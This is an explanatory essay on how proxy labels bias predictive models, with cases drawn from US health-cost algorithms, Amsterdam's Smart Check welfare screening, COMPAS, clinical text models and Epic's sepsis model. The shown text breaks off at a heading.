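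*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that when a model predicts a proxy such as arrest, more inputs often don't give better predictions of the true outcome, contrary to a common belief among designers of risk scores. The paper recommends leaving out any input that, given the other inputs, is correlated with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. For example, if people in a neighbourhood commit slightly less crime than average but police make far more arrests there, adding the neighbourhood to a model would improve its predictions of arrest and worsen its predictions of crime.

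Leaving out group membership works so well in the hospital example because both groups have the same true risks and the blood test does not reveal a patient's group. If the model also had postcodes, it could use them to infer patients' groups and give the places back to A. If one group were sicker than the other at the same blood test result, leaving out group membership would hide a real difference in need.

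### What an unreliable proxy can and cannot do

A proxy may also vary at random, as when two nurses give the same patient different severity ratings. Write a rating as Y = T + ε, where T is the average rating the patient would get from many nurses and ε is one nurse's departure from it. Assume that ε is unrelated to T and to the true outcome. Psychometricians define the *reliability* of the rating as

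r = Var(T) / Var(Y)

This equals the correlation between the ratings of two independent nurses, provided their departures vary equally. Because ε is unrelated to Y*, only T can contribute to the rating's correlation with the intended outcome, so

corr(Y, Y*) = corr(T, Y*) × √r ≤ √r

If a single nurse's rating has a reliability of 0.49, its correlation with the true outcome can be at most 0.7, and it reaches 0.7 only if T correlates perfectly with the outcome. If T correlates with the outcome at 0.5, the rating's correlation is only 0.35. Averaging the ratings of four independent nurses raises the reliability to about 0.79 and the maximum correlation to about 0.89. But if T's correlation with the outcome is 0.5, averaging more ratings can't raise their correlation with the outcome above 0.5.

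Random noise is less harmful in training than in testing. If Y is the true outcome plus noise that averages to zero for every kind of patient, then b(x) is zero and a model with enough data learns the right scores. But in a test against single ratings with a reliability of 0.49, even a perfect predictor would show a correlation of only 0.7, so a buyer who did not know about the noise might reject a good tool.

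Random mistakes in yes-or-no records cannot average to zero for everyone, because the average label error given above, b(x) = α − (α + β) × η(x), depends on the true risk η(x). If clerks enter the wrong answer for 10% of patients at random, a true risk of 2% becomes 11.6% and a true risk of 90% becomes 82%. Even when the records of two groups have the same error rate, their average label errors can differ, which can favour one group. With the same 10% error rate, the errors cancel for a group whose average risk is 50%, but the scores for a group whose average risk is 10% are eight percentage points too high on average.

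### Five ways the records go wrong

α and β do not explain why the records are wrong. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) trace the faults of proxy outcomes to five sources, which they collectively call "target variable bias", using "bias" in its statistical sense. Each source corresponds to part of their causal diagram, which has arrows between a person's recorded characteristics, facts that only the human decision-maker sees, the decision, the true outcome and its proxy.

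*Outcome measurement error* is a systematic difference between what happened and what was recorded. It occurs when an employer uses managers' reviews to measure job performance. It can occur even when nobody's decision affects the outcome, as when people's ratings of toxicity in online comments depend on who they are and how the instructions define toxicity.

The other four sources arise only when past decisions affected the outcome or whether anyone recorded it.

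*Intervention effects* occur because treatment changes outcomes. In the first section's example, antibiotics kept a high-risk patient out of intensive care. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish two questions that developers confuse with ordinary prediction. A school deciding whom to tutor needs to know who would fail without tutoring, and a bank deciding whom to lend to needs to know who would repay if it granted the loan. Both need to predict what would happen under one particular decision, but their records mix the results of different decisions.

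*Selective labels* are outcomes recorded for only some people. A court can see whether a released defendant misses a hearing, but not whether a detained one would have. The detained defendant's outcome is missing from the records, whereas treatment changes an outcome that is still recorded.

*Selection bias* occurs when past decisions depended on people's characteristics, so the people with recorded outcomes differ from those the system will score. If judges detained most defendants from one group, a model has few outcomes from that group to learn from. Guerdan and colleagues cite evidence that models predicting re-arrest perform worse for groups that judges historically denied bail. Of the five sources, this one leads most directly to unfairness, though any of them can cause it by affecting groups unequally.

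*Confounding* occurs when something missing from the records influenced both the decision and the outcome. Suppose 100 patients have identical records, but 20 of them look grey and doctors treat exactly those 20. Without treatment, 12 of the grey patients and 8 of the other 80 would deteriorate. To avoid the effects of treatment, a developer trains the model only on untreated patients, and it predicts a risk of 10%. The true risk without treatment for patients with these records is 20%. The model's estimate is too low because its training data excludes the sickest patients, and the records don't show which patients looked grey.

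Several sources of error can affect a proxy at once, and correcting one may leave the others in place. Guerdan and colleagues compare proposed correction methods and find that most address only one or two of the five sources. Each correction also assumes something about how the proxy relates to the outcome it stands for, and researchers usually cannot confirm that assumption from the records alone.

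### Why testing on the proxy hides the fault

In the hospital example with unequal records, a test on held-back records would lead the hospital to pick the wrong model. Among the current 400 patients, the records will eventually contain 40 cases in A and 8 in B. A model whose ranking gives all 200 places to A reaches A's 40 recorded cases. A model whose ranking gives them to the high-risk patients in both groups reaches 30 in A and 6 in B, a total of 36. The first model scores higher on the test, though it reaches 80 people in need and the second reaches 120.

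Guerdan and colleagues explain this by separating two models that every such system contains. The *measurement model* turns available records into an estimate of the intended outcome, and the *prediction model* learns to forecast that estimate. Often the measurement model is just an unstated decision to treat the proxy, Y, as the intended outcome, Y*. Testing on held-back records can measure how good the forecasts are but not how good the estimate is, because the true outcome is not in the data.

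Researchers who study how people work with AI make the same assumption. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on decisions made with the help of predictions. In 66 of them, the researchers treated the proxy as the true outcome, gave people no information that the model lacked, and assumed that decisions had no effect on outcomes. These simplifications may be harmless in a task like counting jellybeans in a photograph, but they are serious in decisions about who should go to jail.

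Fairness tests on the proxy can fail in the same way. The hospital's scores exactly match the recorded rate of deterioration in all four sets of 100 patients, so an auditor using those records would find the scores equally well calibrated for A and B. But a patient in B who scores 0.06 is three times as likely to be in need as a patient in A who scores 0.1. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, call this mechanism distinct from other sources of algorithmic bias and harder to detect.

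Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, ask when a fairness test on a proxy reveals something about the true outcome. Their criterion, *sufficiency*, requires that people with the same score have the same average outcome, whatever their group. The answer depends on whether the outcome causes the proxy or the proxy causes the outcome.

Hospital visits are a "downstream" proxy for illness because illness causes them. A downstream proxy is unbiased, in the sense used here, if the record doesn't depend on group among people with the same true outcome. Records that miss half the cases in both groups meet this condition, but not records that miss half in group A and 90% in group B. If a system is unfair when measured against an unbiased downstream proxy, it is also unfair when measured against the true outcome. Finding no unfairness on the proxy is weaker evidence,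 because noise may hide a real difference.

A blood pressure reading that stands in for a later stroke is an "upstream" proxy, because high blood pressure contributes to strokes. The proxy is unbiased if people with the same reading have the same chance of a stroke whatever their group. When it is unbiased, a system that passes the fairness test on the proxy also passes on the true outcome, but one that fails on the proxy may still pass on the true outcome unless further assumptions hold.

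Mhasawade and colleagues checked these relationships on simulated data, where they knew the true outcome. In one simulation, a model trained on a biased proxy passed the sufficiency test on that proxy but failed it on the true outcome and on two unbiased proxies. The failure looked smaller on the noisier unbiased proxy, as expected from the limits on noisy proxies.

They then trained models on a synthetic version of the data behind a well-known health algorithm that used spending as a proxy for need. The first model did not use race. Among patients with the same score, white patients had higher spending, while Black patients had more chronic conditions, a measure closer to health. Adding race to the inputs as a fairness repair made spending about equal at the cut-off they studied, but widened the gap in chronic conditions.

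This conclusion assumes that chronic conditions are an unbiased measure of health, but a condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. If Black patients get fewer diagnoses when equally ill, the true gap is wider than the one Mhasawade and colleagues found. They say their method needs at least one unbiased proxy, and leave open how to recognise a biased proxy without one.

Faulty labels can also make unfairness appear to shrink while it grows. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) studies models that outline objects in pictures, scoring them by how much the predicted outline overlaps with the labelled one. In an experiment on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the researchers raised the rate of label corruption from 50% to 75%. The performance gap between groups fell from 11.4% to 10.0% when measured against the faulty labels, but rose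 from 5.5% to 17.0% when measured against clean ones. In other experiments the faulty labels exaggerated the gap, so an auditor cannot correct for them by assuming the true gap is always larger.

For the same reason, forcing a model to meet a fairness target on faulty labels can make it both less accurate and less fair. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) shows that this can happen when training doesn't account for differences in label error rates between groups.

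A rule that selects the same share of each group is less exposed to this problem, because checking that the shares are equal does not require the recorded outcomes. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) reports that this rule withstands several kinds of labelling error better than a rule that equalises the share of qualified people selected from each group. In the hospital example, reserving 100 places for each group would restore the total to 120. This works because A and B are equally ill, which the hospital could not learn from its own records. If B were sicker, equal shares would leave some of B's high-risk patients without places while lower-risk patients in A received them.

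## Does removing bias make a system effective?

A developer who finds that a system favours one group can change the proxy it predicts, or keep the proxy and adjust the model until its results are equal across groups. Researchers studying an American health algorithm changed the proxy, and the new models selected sicker patients and more Black patients. The city of Amsterdam kept its proxy and adjusted a welfare model to correct for bias by nationality. In live use, the model performed no better than caseworkers and was biased in the opposite direction.

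### Spending as a stand-in for illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places in these programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to help decide who gets them. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one widely used algorithm. They had access to its inputs, its scores and the outcome it was trained to predict, which outsiders rarely get.

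The algorithm uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs and past costs but not race, to predict what their care will cost the following year. Its stated goal is to find people with complex health needs, so it uses spending as a proxy for need. That was a reasonable choice because sicker people usually cost more to treat, insurers already record costs, and the Society of Actuaries judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted costs.

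The main sample was 43,539 white and 6,079 Black primary care patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients. A count of conditions depends partly on who gets a diagnosis, so Obermeyer and colleagues also compared laboratory results and blood pressure readings. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

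A fairness test based on cost would have missed this bias. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995, so the same score meant roughly the same cost for both groups. But among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poor transport, too little time for appointments because of work or childcare, discrimination, and mistrust of doctors. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicts these costs accurately will underestimate the needs of Black patients when its predictions are used to measure need.

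To see how this affected who got places, they simulated a correction. They replaced white patients above the cut-off with less healthy Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No retrained model achieved this figure, and the simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, which a working tool would have to predict.

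### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data, again leaving out race. The models differed only in what they predicted: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest in the one-third of the data held back from training.

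| What the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the prediction target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of selected patients, and those selected accounted for 41% more chronic illness than before. The change therefore made the allocation of places both fairer and better targeted at sick patients.

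Whether the programme would also become more effective depends on its purpose. Obermeyer and colleagues say such programmes mainly prevent the sudden deteriorations that lead to emergency care. By that measure, the model trained on chronic conditions did no better than the one trained on total cost, capturing 18.2% of avoidable costs against 18.7%. The model trained on avoidable cost beat the total-cost model on avoidable costs, chronic illness and the share of Black patients. This second result is better evidence that a single new proxy can improve both fairness and effectiveness, because it doesn't depend on treating a count of conditions as the best measure of need.

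These figures describe who would be selected. Nobody gave out places using the new scores and then checked whether patients became healthier. The hospital assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, but Liu and colleagues warn that systems that predict accurately sometimes fail to improve people's lives.

Correcting for race while still using cost as the label would have been less effective. The scores already predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so a fairness correction aimed at cost would have changed little. Mhasawade and colleagues also warn that making a model fairer on a biased proxy, for example by fitting a separate model for each group, can make it unfair on the true outcome. The hospital could have reserved places for Black patients, but it would still have chosen the patients with the highest costs within each group.

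Another simulation by Obermeyer and colleagues gives an idea of how much illness a cost ranking misses. They kept the actual number of people enrolled from each band of cost scores but varied how those people were chosen. Choosing at random within each band would have reached 3.4% of all active chronic conditions, while choosing those with the worst predicted health would have reached 6.4%. Some of this gain came from enrolling more Black patients, but it is so large that it probably also reflects better choices among patients of the same race.

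Doctors corrected only a little of the problem. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if patients had been chosen at random within the cost bands. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health, regardless of their cost scores, would have raised the share to 29.2%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the company changed the label to an index that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84% to 7,758. The company kept the same inputs and training process, and it could change the label because its data already included diagnoses. Choosing among labels may not require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial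 Biases* reports a method that picked the least biased of the same three labels using data from 1,024 patients.

### Adjusting the model in Amsterdam

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to screen welfare applications. The city wanted to avoid repeating a national scandal in which the government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, of childcare benefit fraud. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw later investigated Smart Check with the city's cooperation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the analysis, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project's history.

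A caseworker normally reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Smart Check was supposed to take over the caseworker's initial review, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the applications it investigated.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, using the label "investigation worthy". It admitted that staff could interpret this label differently. The records covered only people who had already been selected for investigation. More than half of the training cases carried the label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The model used 15 inputs, such as a person's assets and previous benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxy features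 such as postcodes.

City officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so they compared the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports published four measures for the original model, and which group the model treated worse depends on the measure.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
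| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures are worse for non-Dutch applicants, while the last is worse for Dutch applicants because flags on them were more often wrong. All but the first depend on staff having correctly judged who needed investigating.

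The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts checked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women, roughly the reverse of the model's pattern.

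The city reweighted the training data to correct the model. Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western applicants in the records carry the label "investigation worthy", and 40 of 100 Western applicants do. The developer can count each labelled non-Western case as 5/6 of a case and each unlabelled one as 5/4, which gives 50 of each. Swapping the weights for Western applicants also gives 50 of each. The weighted data then show no link between nationality and the label. But reweighting doesn't change the labels themselves, so if a caseworker wrongly judged an application suspicious, the model is still trained on that error.

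After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. The gap grew for parents, because Amsterdam had corrected only for nationality. An internal test suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In the Dutch register of government algorithms, the city listed equal treatment as an advantage of the new approach, citing its bias analysis. It left open until the end of the pilot whether the approach was better for residents.

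In the summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through Smart Check. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was about as likely as they were to find applications worth investigating. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. In November the city official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot.

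The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the model was compared with the caseworkers' earlier performance, possibly with different applicants, which is weaker evidence.

Chance may also partly explain the reversal of the bias. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men. If the rate for women were 22% higher, the model would wrongly flag about 98 of them, and a difference of 18 people could easily arise by chance. Neither account gives margins of error.

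Reweighting may not have caused the poor results. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was too low, which isn't surprising given how many training cases carried the label, and says a higher one would have led to fewer investigations. It found the reversed bias harder to explain. Still, the pilot shows that making the city's model pass a fairness test on one set of applications didn't make it good at finding errors, or even keep it fair on the next set.

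Stopping the pilot didn't remove bias from the welfare office either. The city went back to caseworkers, whom its own test had found to be biased against women and Dutch people. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told the reporters that going back was also a decision, and that it left those biases in place.

### Arrests and honest mistakes

Unlike the health company, courts and welfare departments often don't have a better label in their data. COMPAS, for example, uses re-arrest as its proxy for reoffending. As Coston notes, Fogliato and colleagues (2021) question this proxy because arrests may reflect offending more accurately for one race than for another.

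The best-known dispute about COMPAS was over fairness. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool's error rates differed by race, and the tool's maker replied that the same score meant the same risk for everyone. Both sides were comparing scores with arrests. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) points out that a model can satisfy either standard and still preserve bias in the recorded outcome.

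Suppose 30 of every 100 released defendants reoffend in each of two groups, and police arrest 20 of the 30 in one group but only 10 in the other. A court could adjust a model's risk scores so that both groups get the same share of high-risk ratings, matching their equal rates of reoffending. But the model still predicts arrest rather than reoffending. If police mostly patrol the town centre, it will rate someone who lives there as higher risk than someone in the suburbs who is just as likely to reoffend.

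Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had a similar problem when it treated any inaccuracy in a benefit claim as fraud. Suppose two groups make 1,000 claims each, and 20 claims in each group are fraudulent. Another 80 claims in the first group and 180 in the second contain honest mistakes. A model that predicts inaccuracy perfectly flags 100 claims in the first group and 200 in the second, and 260 of these 300 claims are honest mistakes.

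The department could flag equal numbers from both groups by flagging only 100 people in the second. But the model can't distinguish fraud from mistakes, so it would catch only about 10 of that group's 20 frauds. Of the 200 people flagged in both groups, about 170 would have made honest mistakes. The second group would benefit from fewer needless investigations, but the system would still be poor at finding fraud. To improve it, investigators would have to record whether each inaccuracy was deliberate, but intent is hard to prove.

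Developers often respond to a gap between groups by retraining the model with a penalty for unfairness. Coston argues that if a system predicts the wrong thing, developers should instead reconsider what it is meant to predict and whether the task suits prediction.

### The trade-off between accuracy and fairness

Cofone (2025), in the draft paper *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, argues that there is no general trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Many people think there is one, and Cofone collects examples of this view from companies, governments and universities. DARPA, the American military's research agency, wrote in 2023 of "well-studied trade-offs" between the two. Cofone's main argument is that accuracy normally means agreement with the recorded outcome, which is only a proxy for the outcome that people care about. A fairer model may therefore be less accurate on the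 proxy and more accurate on the outcome itself.

Squared error makes it possible to say when this happens. Let f(x) be the best prediction of the proxy, and b(x) the label error from the previous section, meaning how far f(x) lies above the true average outcome. A fairness correction adds some amount d(x) to each score. Measured against the proxy, the average squared error changes by

E[d²]

which can never be negative. With enough data, then, any correction to the best model looks like a loss of accuracy on the records. Measured against the true outcome, the error changes by

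E[d²] + 2E[b × d]

If the labels are sound, b is zero and the loss is real. If the correction counteracts the label error, the second term is negative and may outweigh the first.

Suppose the records put everyone in a group at 20% risk when their true risk is 30%. Then b is −0.1. If the system's scores match the records, adding ten percentage points raises the squared error against the records by 0.01 but lowers it against the truth by 0.01. Adding twenty points makes the scores as much too high as they were too low, and adding more makes them worse than they were originally. If the true risk is 20%, adding ten points raises the error by 0.01 on both measures. The records are the same in both cases, so the developer can't tell from them which case applies.

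The health algorithm shows how an apparent loss in performance may be a gain. The model trained on chronic conditions is worse than the cost model at finding expensive patients, since its top patients account for 12.1% of spending instead of 16.5%, but it is better at finding sick ones. Coston describes another biased label at St George's Medical School, where an algorithm trained on past admissions decisions learned to screen out women and people from racial minorities. Correcting that bias would have made the algorithm worse at copying the old decisions, but quite possibly better at finding good students.

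When the labels are sound, the trade-off can lead to deaths. Suppose a clinic has 100 scans to give out, and biopsies reliably show that a certain tumour affects 8% of people over 60 and 2% of younger adults. Scanning only the older group finds about eight tumours, while giving each group 50 scans finds about five. The clinic might still want to scan some younger people, but it should know that splitting the scans equally means finding about three fewer tumours.

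How much a correction for bias reduces accuracy also depends on what people mean by fairness. Cofone argues that standards such as equal error rates can't conflict with accuracy, because they are about accuracy. This argument is weaker than his point about proxies. If a test misses 10% of cases in men and 20% in women, raising the men's rate to 20% would equalize the rates without helping anyone.

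Some unfairness comes from poor prediction, and in those cases a developer can improve fairness and accuracy together, even when the labels are sound. Mhasawade and colleagues explain that if people with the same score have different average outcomes depending on their group, the model is not predicting as well as it could for at least one group. If the same blood test result signals a higher risk in women than in men, for example, a model that takes sex into account would be more accurate for both. Cofone also cites research showing that developers can sometimes find a fairer model among several that are about equally accurate.

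Amsterdam had some warning that the quality of its records would matter. In 2020 a researcher named Goedhart completed a study at the city government comparing methods for making algorithms fairer. According to *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, an account from the Dutch statistics office CBS, she found that the methods don't always work as promised, and concluded that the trade-off between fairness and predictive power depends mainly on the quality of the initial data.

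Nobody can say for certain whether reweighting should have made Smart Check more or less accurate. It should have made the model more accurate if staff had been too quick to label foreigners' applications as suspicious, but less accurate if those applications really did contain more errors. The city's test of its caseworkers gives little support to the first possibility, because they wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others. But the test relied on experts' opinions of which applications deserved investigation, and those opinions may have been biased too.

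## How do claims come to exceed what the training data measure?

Amsterdam trained Smart Check on its staff's past decisions and hoped it would find applicants' errors. Developers of medical software often do something similar, because hospital records contain many decisions, such as who got a referral, a diagnosis or antibiotics. A model can predict those decisions well while capturing little about the illness behind them. Yet even without anyone lying, the tool's stated function may have become finding the illness or choosing the best treatment by the time a hospital reads about it.

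### Three tools with the wrong target

In *Burying the Lead*, Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues (2025) traced how claims come to exceed what the training data measure in published research. They searched two databases for papers from January 2023 to June 2024 on tools that analyse the free text in patients' records to support clinical decisions. Of the 72 articles they found, ten were eligible and described the development of such a tool. For each, they worked out what the tool would have to predict to meet its clinical goal and who would have to supply the labels, then compared this ideal with what the model was trained to predict. The two clearly differed in three papers.

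Fudickar and colleagues wanted a model that would send each patient with lower back pain to the treatment that would help most. Their data showed where doctors had referred each patient, but not whether the patient got better. If doctors habitually sent some patients for injections when exercise would have helped more, the model would learn to do the same, and a test on held-back records would count those referrals as correct.

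De Hond and colleagues wanted to detect depression earlier in people receiving cancer treatment, because clinicians often miss it. Their label was a recorded diagnosis, so patients with undiagnosed depression were labelled as not depressed in the training data. Suppose 100 patients are depressed and clinicians diagnose 40 of them. A model that reproduces the records perfectly finds those 40 and none of the 60 whom the developers set out to help. A model that matches the records less closely might flag some of the 60, since they resemble the diagnosed patients, but each would count as a false alarm when checked against the records. The team tried several other proxies for undiagnosed depression and found none good enough.

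Abdel-Hafez and colleagues built a tool to sort referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists by urgency, following a hospital's written criteria. They trained it on old triage decisions, which did not always follow the criteria and sometimes predated them. They used these decisions because too few records followed the criteria and relabelling the rest by hand would have taken too long.

### How the limitation disappears

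In all three cases, the available dataset determined what the model would predict. The teams knew what data they lacked. The back-pain team, for example, wrote that somebody would have to follow patients over time and record how their treatment turned out. All three teams continued without the data they needed.

The three teams carried on because they could still pursue other goals. The back-pain team could test whether adding text from patients' records made its predictions more accurate. That comparison is fair if both models predict the same thing, but it assumes that the gain will persist once the right target is available. The other two teams had wanted to make decisions better and faster. Their data could not support better decisions, so they pursued faster ones. Kernahan and colleagues object that neither team discussed whether one goal depended on the other. If staff have to check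 every suggested triage category against the written criteria, the tool may save them little time.

Academic developers also want to publish, and a paper can be useful even if the tool doesn't meet its clinical goal, because other researchers need to know about failed attempts and missing data. But the paper is only useful if it makes clear that the tool fell short.

All three papers discuss the problem in their main text, but their summaries leave it out. The back-pain abstract says that the extra text makes models more accurate in "suggesting optimal treatments", which Kernahan and colleagues class as factually wrong. They class the other two summaries as accurate but missing vital context. The depression summary says the model identifies patients "at risk for depression" but doesn't mention that it was trained only on formal diagnoses. The triage summary says the model sorts referrals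 "based on clinical prioritization criteria guidelines". Calling this accurate seems generous, since many of the labels did not follow the guidelines.

These omissions saved very little space in the abstract, since "predicts which treatment doctors will choose" is about as short as "suggests optimal treatments". The wording matters because other people repeat the summary. Kernahan and colleagues worry that developers of later versions will lose track of the limitation, which will then resurface when a hospital installs the tool. They recommend that teams design datasets around the clinical goal and decide in advance what result would make them stop.

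Finding this fault in three papers out of ten is weak evidence of how common it is, as Kernahan and colleagues acknowledge. Even if the ten were a random sample of such papers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The researchers had no access to the datasets and relied on what each paper disclosed, so their method is best at catching candid developers. The other seven papers may have had the same fault without mentioning it. These were all research papers, so it is unclear whether the same thing happens with products that hospitals use every day.

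### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, and prompt antibiotics and fluids save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for electronic health records, released a model that calculates a sepsis score from 0 to 100 for each patient several times an hour. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. According to Fierce Healthcare, the company said the score indicates "the probability of a likelihood of sepsis" and helps clinicians identify cases that are hard to spot. The second claim is more valuable, because doctors gain little from an alert about a patient they are already treating for sepsis.

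Epic's fact sheet gave the model an accuracy of 76% to 83%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. These percentages are values of the *AUC*, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve shows how the share of sepsis cases that a model flags rises with the share of other patients it wrongly flags, as the cut-off for an alert becomes more lenient. The area under the curve has a simpler meaning. Pick one patient with sepsis and one without at random, and call their scores S₁ and S₀. Then

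AUC = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½ × P(S₁ = S₀)

The AUC of a sepsis model is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 9 and 4, and three patients without it score 6, 3 and 2. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average. The AUC doesn't depend on how common sepsis is, so a hospital can't learn from it what share of alerts will be correct.

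In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, which they called "substantially worse" than the figure from Epic, the developer. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms. Epic disputed the study.

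Part of the disagreement was about the proxy for sepsis. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes alone. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he called this definition imprecise and "not the one that is clinically meaningful". A billing code shows that a hospital charged for treating sepsis, but it is a poor guide to when the sepsis began, and an early warning system depends on timing. Both AUCs could be correct, because they measured success at different tasks.

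Accuracy also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Those hospitals particularly need a good warning system. A review by Northwell Health, reported by TechTarget, covered 22 outside evaluations of Epic's prediction tools and put the sepsis model's AUC at 0.65.

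### Sepsis, or the suspicion of sepsis?

Doctors often start treating sepsis before a patient meets the formal criteria. The first version of Epic's model used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's order for them could raise the score that was supposed to alert the doctor. Researchers call this *label leakage* because information about the answer gets into the inputs.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the model's accuracy came from scores calculated after doctors had acted. They studied 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They treated four kinds of order as signs that a clinician suspected sepsis: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) and a lactate test, which can show that tissues are short of oxygen.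 In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. They then took the highest score before a cut-off time in each stay, repeated this with progressively earlier cut-offs, and counted a score of six or more as an alert, as the hospital did.

| Scores they counted | AUC | Sepsis cases with an alert | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
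| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the criteria and before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The apparently excellent result in the first row includes credit for flagging patients whose sepsis was already established. In the last row, 5% of alerts were correct, but about 5% of all patients had sepsis, so an alert at that stage gave a doctor almost no information.

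Leakage explains only part of the fall in accuracy, because sepsis is also harder to predict earlier in a stay, when less information is available. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues trained a simple comparison model on vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not current orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUC of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests that the model relied on clinicians' orders as well as patients' physical condition. The method may also have understated both models' accuracy, because a patient with sepsis might have only a few hours of scores before the first order, while a patient without it could have days of scores, and so more chances of a high one.

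Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said the team suspected that some of the data encoded clinicians' suspicion, "perhaps unintentionally". According to Becker's Hospital Review, an Epic spokesperson replied that several organisations had studied the same model in clinical use, with different workflows, and had published on its positive effect on patients' outcomes. Kamran and colleagues did not test this claim about effectiveness. It could be true even if the scores contain little early information, for example because alerts prompt nurses to look at patients again. However, Kamran and colleagues cite one study in which patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics any sooner when a hospital used the model.

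### The second version

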